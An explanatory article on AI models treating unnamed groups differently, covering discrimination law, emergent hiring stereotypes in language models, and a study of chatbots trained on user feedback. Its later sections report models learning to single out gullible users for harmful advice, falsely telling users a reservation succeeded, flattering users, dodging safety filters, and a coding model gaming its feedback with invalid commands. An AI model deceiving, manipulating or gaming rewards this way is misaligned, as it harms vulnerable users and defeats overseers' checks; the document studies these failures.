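# When AI models treat unnamed groups of people differently: detection, law and training

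## What it means to single out a group that people cannot name

Companies and public bodies use machine-learning models to sort people by patterns learned from past cases. A bank, for instance, can train a model on the records of earlier borrowers, and the model then scores new applicants by the combinations of data that went together with unpaid debts. Suppose that such a model rejects nearly everyone who uses a certain browser, scrolls through the application form in a certain rhythm and has a certain mix of sites in their web history. Suppose also that these applicants have the same mix of sexes, ages and origins as the country as a whole. Discrimination law mostly works from lists of characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity, and this combination is not on any list and has no name. The applicants do not know that they have anything in common, and the bank may not know it either.

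The example is hypothetical, but data of this kind do carry information about credit. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) tested how well the traces people leave when they visit or register on a website predict whether they will default. Across more than 250,000 observations, even simple traces were at least as informative as credit bureau scores. Staff of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, found in January 2025 that sellers can use signals as fine as mouse movements on a page to set prices for individual customers, but the law firm BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) points out that the staff paper discusses only hypothetical uses.

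### Three types of group

Sandra Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, offers a scheme in which the loan applicants have a place. Wachter, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguishes three types of group on which an AI system can base a decision:

1. Protected groups, such as women or an ethnic minority, together with their proxies, meaning neutral-looking features that correlate with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it.
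2. Unprotected but understandable groups. Wachter's examples include dog owners, sad teenagers, video gamers, single parents, gamblers and the poor. Anyone can say what a dog owner is, but no discrimination statute mentions dogs.
3. Incomprehensible groups, whose defining features or whose boundaries people cannot understand.

Wachter's term "algorithmic group" covers both unprotected and incomprehensible groups. By assumption, neither kind correlates with a protected characteristic. If one did, a court could treat the group as a proxy and the existing rules would apply. People based decisions on groups such as gamblers long before computers did. On her account, AI adds more occasions to use such groups and more correlations involving them. If someone found a link between playing video games and later earnings, gamers could start to lose loans and insurance, or stop seeing certain job advertisements.

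In this scheme, a group can be incomprehensible for two reasons. First, the model may use features that are too small, too numerous or too complex for a human observer to interpret, such as single pixels of a picture, mouse movements or other electronic signals. Second, the boundary of the group may be incomprehensible even when people understand the features. Wachter's example is a program that sorts social media users into friendship clusters by how often they use particular words. Everybody understands the words and what it means to count them, but the rule that separates the clusters may combine thousands of counts in a way that matches no distinction people make.

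### Discrimination, proxies and clusters

Discrimination in the legal sense requires a protected ground, which is a characteristic on which the law forbids unequal treatment. EU law recognises a direct and an indirect form. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably, because of that origin, than someone else in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

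In the 1980s, a British medical school used a program that directly discriminated against women and non-white applicants. An employee had written it to imitate the school's human selectors, and gave both groups negative weightings so that its results would match theirs (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, 2025). Wachter's example of indirect discrimination is poor conditions for part-time staff, which usually disadvantage women more than men. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), the law lets defendants justify indirect discrimination much more widely than direct discrimination, for which only a few exceptions exist. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives an example of such an exception, a women's clothing brand that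 hires only women as models.

American lawyers speak of disparate treatment and disparate impact, and writers on algorithmic fairness often equate these with the European pair. The match is loose. In the US Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about promotion exams for firefighters, disparate treatment means that an employer treated someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and the plaintiff has to establish a discriminatory intent or motive. The EU directive's definition of direct discrimination contains no such requirement. So "disparate treatment" is narrower than it sounds. In everyday English the loan applicants have certainly received it; in the American legal sense they have not, since no protected trait played any part. Disparate impact, which the Court first recognised in 1971, needs no intent. It does need a protected trait, and an employer can defend a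 practice as job-related and necessary for the business. (For credit the idea has lost ground: Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the federal consumer finance regulator removed it from its lending rules from July 21, 2026.)

Two hypothetical cases from Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius show how much depends on the protected ground. An electricity company looks at customers who drive one model of car, live in one postal code and were born between 1981 and 1987. Over five years, 5% of them disappeared owing an average of €1,000, which comes to €50 for each customer in the group. The company demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone who fits the description and €100 from their neighbours. In the first version, 90% of the group has dark skin and 95% of the neighbours are white. The company does not know this, so it has used a proxy for skin colour by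 accident, and a lawyer would usually call the result indirect discrimination.

In the second version, the car, postal code, birth years and deposit stay the same, but the group has the same ethnic make-up, age structure and share of women as the whole country. The customers pay as much as before, but they can no longer link the rule to a protected ground. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius admit that this version is far-fetched and caution that the two situations overlap in real cases. In many countries, for example, poverty correlates with skin colour, so a rule that disadvantages poor people also disadvantages ethnic minorities. Anyone who thinks they have found a purely algorithmic group should therefore first check whether it is an unnoticed proxy for a protected ground.

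A proxy is a feature or combination of features, while a cluster is a set of cases that an algorithm has grouped because their data are similar. To form a cluster, the algorithm needs a measure of how similar two cases are, but no label for the set and no outcome to predict. Membership in a cluster can itself be a proxy for a trait such as ethnicity, as it would be if nine in ten members shared one. Wachter also warns that clusters may be so mixed, in gender for example, that they conceal that a procedure as a whole treats women worse.

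### When a group counts as legible

Wachter's line between understandable and incomprehensible groups is less firm than her definitions suggest. She counts web history among the features that people cannot interpret, yet a web history is a list of pages, and "people who visited betting sites last month" is a clear description of a group. She also calls the word-frequency clusters incomprehensible partly because society does not traditionally sort people by such rules, but a rule can be unfamiliar and still easy to state.

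A group can be easy to identify even when the reason for singling it out is obscure. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that some Dutch car insurers charged customers extra if their house number included a letter, as in 4A or 20C. Few people would have thought of these customers as a group, and no discrimination statute lists them, but anyone could identify them from their addresses. The reason for the surcharge is harder to see, though presumably the insurers had found a correlation with accidents.

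A workable test of whether a group is human-legible is whether people can describe it and whether that description predicts who belongs to it in new cases. If a group passes both parts of the test but nobody had named it before, it was merely missing from the list.

Suppose one of the word-frequency clusters described earlier holds a tenth of all users. An analyst reads the posts of fifty members and fifty non-members and writes down "people who post about football at weekends". That settles the first question, but the description may fit only the fifty members it came from, because people find themes in almost any pile of cases. To test it, the analyst asks colleagues who have not seen the program's output to sort 200 new users by the description. About 20 of the 200 will be in the cluster. If the colleagues pick 20 people and 15 of them are members, the description works, since 20 random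 picks would have caught about two. The overall share of correct answers would be a poor measure here, because someone who said "not a member" every time would score 90%.

A description can tell people which group they are in without mentioning what the program computes. "Football fans", for example, can predict membership well even though the program uses only word counts.

If a description predicts new cases, the group is legible. Failing to find one shows only that these people did not succeed with the time and tools they had; others might. Results also come in degrees, since a description may catch half of the members and miss the rest. Each result applies to a particular group in a particular model, not to a type of data. In the loan example, if "fast scrollers on an old browser" picks out most of the people whom the model refuses because of this pattern, the group is legible, however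 odd it seems. If no phrase does better than guessing, the group is incomprehensible in Wachter's sense, at least for now.

### Targeting and ordinary sorting

A group's legibility depends on what people can say about it, which is a separate matter from whether a model wrongs it. An obvious difficulty in judging whether a model wrongs a group is that every classifier sorts people. Wachter readily acknowledges this in a conversation with the science writer David Sutcliffe, *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022). They discuss "fast-scrollers" whom a lender turns down, alongside harmless cases such as keeping suitcases off escalators. An employer may insist on Spanish speakers, and an advertiser may want to reach Spanish-speaking owners of Labradors. Wachter does not want to forbid these uses, and she bases her proposal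 to extend discrimination law on the harm that some groupings do.

Thirty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a billion combinations, so everyone belongs to an enormous number of groups, and some of these are bound to do badly under any system. At the extreme, "everyone the model refused" is a group that the model treats worse than the rest. If that counted as discrimination, any model that refused anyone would be discriminating. The group therefore has to be identifiable by something other than the decision itself, even if only by a cluster number inside the model.

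Treatment counts as targeting, rather than sorting, if it is adverse, it recurs, and relevant differences between the group's members and other people do not explain it. Nobody has to intend it. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) defines algorithmic discrimination as members of a protected class systematically getting unfavourable outcomes that their other characteristics do not justify. If the definition is not limited to protected classes, it is nearly the test needed here.

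Adverse treatment is usually easy to recognise. Refusing someone a loan is adverse, but showing them an advertisement for a different brand of dog food is not. The pattern also has to recur with new applicants, to rule out chance. An analyst who compares 1,000 arbitrary groups with everyone else, using the usual 5% significance threshold, should expect about 50 of them to stand out by chance. A single mistake does not qualify either. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a customer, Alice, who has never missed a payment but must pay the €1,000 deposit because she fits the profile. The prediction is wrong about her, as it is about 95% of her group. But any forecast from group averages makes such errors, so her case alone is no evidence that the company treats the group worse than its record warrants.

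The main difficulty is telling whether the group differs from other people in a relevant way. If the refused loan applicants would have repaid as reliably as accepted applicants with the same income and debts, the model is targeting them. If they would have defaulted more often, their browser and scrolling help predict risk, which would explain the refusals. The bank will struggle to tell which is true because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

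People can still dispute whether a practice is fair when the prediction behind it is accurate. In another of Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius's examples, an American online store charged rural customers more because they had few shops nearby, so poorer people paid higher prices. The store could explain its pricing, as could the Dutch insurers who charged by house number. A test that accepts accurate prediction as an explanation would allow both practices. That is a real drawback, but such a test can be applied using data, without first settling the argument over whether charging by house number is fair.

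It makes more sense to look for recurrence across people, within one version of a model, than over years. Wachter stresses that algorithmic groups may be short-lived: an applicant can lose a job today because of a browser and tomorrow because of shopping habits, and users of one browser do not always do better than others. A test that required a pattern to last for years would miss much of what worries her. A lender that handles 100,000 applications before it retrains its model can refuse a great many people for the same unexplained combination. If the combination changes from one applicant to the next, they have good reason to complain that the model is erratic, but it has not singled out a group.

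## Language models that invent biases about made-up groups

The bank has difficulty judging the applicants it refused, but researchers can avoid this problem by inventing applicants and fixing their chances of success in advance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method to test language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. Their hiring task had four fictional groups whose members were equally good at every job. The models still gave different groups different kinds of work, and the most capable models did so more strongly than people who had done the same task.

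### The hiring game

The model plays a consultant to the mayor of Toma City, whose residents come from four ancestral villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model has one job to fill and four new applicants, one from each village. It knows only which village each applicant comes from. It picks one, learns at once whether the hire worked out, and earns a point if it did. Its instructions are to make as many good hires as possible. Each outcome is drawn at random, and every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so any way of choosing, including always picking the Tufa applicant, earns 36 points on average.

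The 20 occupations in the game fall into four classes, based on the warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each model and each style of prompt. One style asked only for an answer, and the other asked the model to write out its reasoning first. The November 2025 version lists 16 models. Yildirim (2026) counts 15 in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, an article about the revised study. The article again ranks OpenAI's reasoning model o3 highest for sorting applicants by village.

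Wu and colleagues measure the sorting with entropy, which here expresses how evenly a group's hires spread over the four job classes. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the group's hires in each class, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 bits when all the hires fall in one class and 2 bits when they spread evenly. The stratification index is 2 minus the entropy, averaged over groups and runs.

Suppose that the Tufas get ten jobs: eight in the first class, one in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. The entropy is 0.26 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.92 bits, so the Tufas contribute 2 − 0.92 = 1.08 to the average. A lottery would also score above zero, because ten random hires rarely spread evenly over four classes. The 2025 version gives these scores:

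| Who or what assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Frontier models, on average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answer only | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

"Frontier" here means the leading models of 2025. Measuring by job class can reveal differences that counting hires would miss, since each village could get ten jobs while one of them supplied all the janitors. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes the same problem in real hiring software, where overall averages hid racial disparities in particular jobs.

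A high score on the index shows that a model treated the villages unequally, but not necessarily that it gave each one its own type of work. A group with a single hire has an entropy of zero and contributes the full 2, whatever the job was. A model that gave 37 jobs of all kinds to Tufas and one to each other village would therefore score about 1.5.

Within each family of models, the newer and larger ones scored higher. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku, which scored slightly below random assignment. Benchmarks that test one question at a time usually show the opposite trend, although Wu and colleagues note that models that pass them can still discriminate in subtler ways. They attribute the stronger models' higher scores to more precise inferences from past outcomes. If that is right, Haiku's even hiring was no sign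 of fairness, because a model that doesn't use its past results can't form a bias from them.

### How early successes turn into a stereotype

Psychologists had already found the effect in people. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (2022), Bai, Fiske and Griffiths trace it to a trade-off between exploring (trying an option to learn about it) and exploiting (staying with one that has worked).

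In one simulation, a player starts with an expected success rate of 50% for each of four groups. It picks one group at random, say the reds, and the interaction succeeds. Its estimate for the reds rises to 67%, and after a second success to 75%, while the other three stay at 50% because it has learned nothing about them. The reds are therefore the most likely choice in the next round too. When nine out of ten interactions succeed, the player has little reason to switch. It ends up with a fairly accurate estimate for the reds and estimates that are too low for the other groups, even though it started with no prejudice and updated its estimates correctly.

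People behaved similarly. In the larger of two experiments, players who chose their own partners picked their favourite group about 20 times in 40 rounds and their least favoured group about six times. They then guessed that the favourite would help them 84 times out of 100 and the least favoured 52 times, when the true figure for both was 90.

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, added the 20 occupations and tested 1,310 people. Players now generalised from one job to similar ones. Those who found that Rekus made good custodians then hired Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers, and so formed an impression of what Rekus were like. People who only watched the mayor hire at random saw the villages as more alike.

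The same thing can happen to a whole labour market. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) shows mathematically that a biased belief can arise and last even if every firm is rational and unprejudiced and all workers start with the same prospects. Language models seem especially prone to such beliefs. Wu and colleagues point out that in simpler games of this type, the models tend to settle on the first option that succeeds.

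A village that supplied the doctors in one run often did something else in the next, which suggests that the models did not bring the bias with them. If "Weki", for example, resembled a word with bad associations in the training data, the same village should have ended up in the same jobs every time. Wu and colleagues measured how much each village's mix of jobs differed between runs, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The frontier models averaged 0.52 and people averaged 0.47.

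They also tested directly for initial leanings by giving five models one vacancy at a time, each in a fresh conversation with no earlier results to learn from. They computed the index over 400 such hires, and the scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Because all the scores were below the 0.25 for random assignment, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models started without associations between villages and jobs.

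That comparison is too lenient. The 0.25 comes from games with 40 hires, and unevenness due to chance shrinks as the number of hires grows. With 400 random hires, the index would be about 0.02. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.04, started out nearly neutral, and its bias must have come almost entirely from the game. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning, at 0.23, probably had an initial leaning, though perhaps only towards certain names or positions in the list. It also varied least between runs, at 0.30, so its high score in the table may partly reflect a preference that the game then amplified. The test left out o3, but o3 varied between runs about as much as people did.

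### Attempts to make the models explore

If too little exploration causes the sorting, encouraging exploration should reduce it. One way to do this is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Wu and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for four models. Three showed no significant change, and Qwen's score fell only to 0.91. Having models write out their reasoning lowered most scores slightly, but often by no more than chance could explain.

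The researchers then cut the success rate from 90% to 10% for everyone, because at 90% the first choice usually works and there is little reason to look further. Scores fell, but unevenly. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 with written reasoning and 1.23 without it. GPT-4o did best in this setting, so the researchers asked it what share of the population could succeed in each job. They used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the success rates. Under these more realistic conditions, GPT-4o scored 0.60 with written reasoning and 0.82 without it, both well above the score for random assignment.

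More information about the candidates also helped. In a separate task, models assigned refugees to Canadian cities. The refugees belonged to four very small peoples from Siberia and the Caucasus, about whom the models were unlikely to have firm associations. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index for ethnic group by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. But the index measures only sorting by ethnic group, so a model that starts to sort refugees by age instead will get a better score, even though age is also a protected ground in many laws.

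Wu and colleagues changed the instructions in four ways. One version added the sentence "Try to be fair in your decisions." Another told the model that it valued equality and fairness, among other things, and Claude Sonnet 4 then refused to play. A third described Toma City as a place that values diversity. These three changes sometimes lowered the scores, but by much less than the fourth, a bonus for variety. With the bonus, almost every model spread its hires more evenly than random assignment would, and only Gemini remained biased.

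The way the bonus was calculated explains much of this. Each hire earned an extra 1/(1 + n) points, where n is the number of people from the same village whom the model had already hired for that class of job. Suppose a model has hired three Tufas as doctors or in similar jobs and estimates that a fourth has a 90% chance of succeeding. Hiring the fourth Tufa would earn an expected 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 points. The first Weki would earn a full bonus point, so hiring a Weki scores higher on average if the model estimates their chance of success at more than 15%. The prompt described the rule in words, without the formula, but made it clear that the bonus shrank with each hire from the same village. An appeal to fairness, by contrast, doesn't change the scoring, and a model can interpret it as a request to hire from whichever village has the best record.

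Still, the bonus rewards almost exactly what the index measures. Its success is good evidence that models pursue a stated goal, but weaker evidence that they have stopped generalising about villages. Bai and colleagues could check for such generalising in people by asking for ratings after the game. A similar bonus made the players' hiring much more even and also brought their impressions of the villages closer together, though by less.

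A bonus can also lower the success rate of hiring. This happened when Wu and colleagues ran a version in which each village really was best suited to one class of job, because the bonus penalised correct choices. An employer rarely knows beforehand whether groups differ in this way.

Exploration can avoid this sacrifice. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé-screening program that gives extra credit to applicants who might turn out much better than predicted. On recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm, it chose a more diverse set of candidates than the firm's own process did, and its candidates were more likely to be hired eventually. Conventional algorithms also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The evidence comes from one firm, but rewarding uncertainty about applicants seems a better model for employers than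 a payment for even numbers, because it gives them a reason to explore even if groups do differ.

### From Toma City to real employers

The four villages count as understandable groups in Wachter's scheme because every applicant carries a label showing which village they belong to. They are missing from the usual lists only because they are fictional. If they existed, a court might well regard an ancestral village as a matter of ethnic origin, which the law protects. But nobody could have listed the stereotypes in advance, since they differ from run to run. An auditor who tests a model for known prejudices before an employer starts using it will miss any that form later. The game does not test whether models would generalise in the same way about people who share no label, like the fast scrollers in the loan example.

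In the game, the models were not retrained between rounds and learned only from the conversation, where they could reread every earlier result. A hiring model that screens each application in a new conversation has no such record, so it cannot form a bias in this way. A model that keeps notes on past hires could, although employers often wait months to find out whether a hire was good, and applications contain far more information than a village name.

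The effect on applicants also depends on whether employers pool their results. If ten models learn separately, each may favour a different village, and an applicant whom one employer rejects can try another. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested the effect of pooling with ten copies of GPT-4o that hired from ten equally productive groups over 200 rounds. Every group received between 5% and 15% of all hires when each copy saw only its own results, but about 80% of hires went to a single group when the copies saw one another's results.

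Gao and Bai gave GPT-4o prepared summaries of each group's record because it is not built for numerical inference. The summaries may have made small differences look more important. But networks of human players showed the same pattern, and *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the study, extends the finding to hiring professionals. This work is the closest thing to a replication of the Toma City result, but it is not independent, since Bai worked on both. Pooling helped when one group really was more productive, because the models found that group sooner. When all groups were equal, pooling did not benefit employers, and applicants from the other nine groups had to compete for about a fifth of the jobs.

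## Chatbots that learn to single out easily influenced users

The biases in the hiring game ended with the conversation, but a company can make differences in treatment permanent if it retrains its chatbot on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, a few of whom rewarded harmful replies. The chatbots learned to recognise those few users and encouraged them to gamble, steal or take drugs, while giving the others sound advice.

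Companies have good reasons to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which cost nothing and show what customers like. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to judge replies. A model generally has no information about the annotator, so it can only learn what pleases annotators on average. But it often has information about a user, from earlier messages or a memory feature, and can learn what pleases that kind of user.

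### The training loop

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Each round of their training had four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, typically in 160 conversations per environment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the opening situations in advance.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
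3. The researchers keep the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, which makes ten of each. These stand in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.
4. They update the model on these examples and return to the first step, until the ratings stop rising.

The update uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Many older methods need pairs of replies to the same message, labelled to show which is better. Users rarely supply such pairs, but KTO only needs each reply to be rated good or bad. For each reply, it computes r = log(π/π₀), where π is the reply's probability under the model in training and π₀ is its probability under a fixed reference copy. Training then raises σ(β(r − z)) for good replies and σ(β(z − r)) for bad ones, where z measures how far the model has drifted from the copy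 overall, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, sets how fast the curve flattens.

Training makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, but a reply whose probability has already shifted a long way has little further effect. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and that each further gain counts for less. No step in the loop refers explicitly to groups of users.

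### Four settings

In the first experiments, all the simulated users gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, meaning that a harmful reply could win a high rating. In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, anger or drug use and want approval for giving in to it. After training, the model told a chef who was nervous about a critic's visit that a small hit of heroin was a great idea. In the booking setting, the tool for making reservations always fails, but the error message goes only to the model, which learned to tell users that it had made the reservation.

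In the third setting, users seek advice about doing something risky, such as skipping a dose of medication after an organ transplant. The simulation gives those who go ahead a pleasant experience, so they rate the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. In the political setting, users reveal their views in how they phrase a question, and the model learned to agree with them, to the point of praising Stalin's use of force. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although new behaviour can arise under this method only through random variation in the model's replies.

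### When only 2% of users reward harm

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants approval for a relapse, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in this setting. In the conversations about overspending, for example, the gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving properly with the other 98%.

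The average ratings, on the scale from 1 to 10, show the effect of the mix:

| Therapy model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained only with gameable users encouraged everyone, and the other users strongly disliked it. The model trained with both kinds of users improved its ratings with both, but it pleased gameable users less than the first model did, so it had not learned to exploit them as fully.

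Some of the measured gap in harm scores between the two groups may come from GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that judged which replies were harmful. On milder topics such as overeating, it counted encouragement as harmful only if it could tell that the user was gullible. The ratings do not depend on this judge, and neither does Williams and colleagues' comparison of "twins", two users who differ only in their character traits. Both twins are a restaurant owner called Mateo who shouts at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered one help with his anger and told the other to shout more often.

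### What marked the group

In the main experiment, each conversation began with notes like those a memory feature might store: name, age, occupation, problem, history, habits of thought and character traits. For gameable users, the researchers asked Claude for traits implying that the person was "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist". According to the second Mateo's notes, for instance, he considers the chatbot's advice infallible. For the other users, the researchers asked for traits of an independent person who makes their own decisions.

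Anyone who read the notes could have named this group. The description "people who trust the chatbot too much" would also identify its members in new cases, so the group is human-legible and was only missing from the usual list. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the cue. In a run where 10% of users were gameable, the model wrote that a man with a methamphetamine addiction depended on it for guidance and that it should therefore validate his beliefs. Its reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

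Since the word "gullible" almost gives the answer away, Williams and colleagues tried four other cues, this time with half of the users gameable:

- Favourite colour. The notes of gameable users mention something red, such as a lucky armband, and those of the others something blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users.
- Clear differences in the first message, with no notes at all. The model learned this quickly too.
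- Subtle differences in the first message. The model struggled when it had to judge from that message alone, but did better after seeing the user's next one.
- No difference at the start. The model could tell users apart only by how they responded to its first reply.

In the last two versions, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. The red group, like the Dutch drivers with a letter in their house number, is odd but easy to describe. The subtle version comes closest to a group without a name. Williams and colleagues found its members hard to tell from other users at first sight. But all three gameable users whose sample messages they print ask the chatbot for its view, and only one of the three other users comes close to doing so. Six messages are too few to prove much, but having readers sort a few hundred by this description could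 settle whether people can recognize the group.

Combining these results with the 2% figure would be a mistake. The ratings in the table allow a rough estimate of how sure a model must be that a user is gameable before a harmful reply raises its expected rating. Such a reply gains about 8.6 − 4.3 = 4.3 points with a gameable user and loses about 6.8 − 1.4 = 5.4 with anyone else, so it breaks even when the chance that the user is gameable is 5.4/(4.3 + 5.4), or about 56%. If half of all users are gameable, a weak hint is enough to reach that level. If 2% are, the cue has to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users. A note about gullibility easily meets that standard, but a slight difference in phrasing probably does not.

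### How an average hides the harm

Suppose that a chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of them gameable, and that before training it gives a harmful reply to 1% of each group. After training, it gives one to all 20 gameable users and still to 1% of the other 980. The average rate is then

0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 3%.

The rate rises from 1% to 100% for the targeted group, but the average across all users rises only from 1% to 3%, which could be mistaken for noise in a small test. With 2% of users gameable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none that involve a gameable user.

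Satisfaction scores are even more misleading. With the ratings in the table, the average for a population with 2% gameable users rises from 6.74 to 7.13 after training, so the company would see an improvement. Splitting the scores by group wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the users the chatbot harms also rate it higher than before.

### Remedies and tests that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm.

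The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried four versions, including one with a long list of ethical principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often reduced harm, but none worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model began to talk users out of booking. It warned one person who wanted a festival pass that watching several films with subtitles can be tiring. In a talk on the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) compares this to whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward manipulation after a developer removes one form of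 it.

Three public tests did not reveal the problem. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one in answers to quiz questions and the other in feedback on a text. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse.

| Therapy model | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
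| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Only gameable users | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The test questions come without notes about a gullible user, so they never trigger the behaviour, which means dilution cannot explain the score. The safety data greatly improved the scores but did not make the therapy model much safer, which could give a developer false confidence. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations of the kind used in training, but outsiders usually cannot do that because only the developer has them.

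### Simulated users and a small model

The obvious objection is that no real people took part. The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, and the users followed these instructions far more consistently than people would. In the therapy setting, a version of Llama-3-8B played both the chatbot and the user, so the ratings may reflect that model's quirks. The chatbot was also small even for 2024, with 8 billion parameters.

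Williams and colleagues answer that the simulated users don't have to resemble most people, because if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies, a model can learn to find them during training. They add that repeated trials on real users would be expensive and, in a setting such as addiction, ethically doubtful. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human judgements can teach models to mislead the people judging them. As for model size, harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

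The reply about a small fraction is convincing only if something in the text also identifies these users, as the break-even estimate shows. The Gemma experiments show that harm emerges in larger models, but the 2% result comes from Llama.

### Evidence from real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

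OpenAI's internal tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and relied on the positive results. As in the simulation, user ratings encouraged harmful agreement and aggregate measures failed to show it. OpenAI does not report that the model singled out a group.

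*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding assistant's model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool. The model learned to avoid bad marks by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Here, too, the model exploited the feedback without targeting any particular users.

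Real users sometimes give troubling conversations higher ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than the baseline. This supports the assumption that some people reward replies that may harm them, but it does not show that training taught Claude to treat those people differently.

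The closest follow-up suggests that targeting depends on what information the model has. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts asking whether the poster was at fault in a quarrel. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in half of them.

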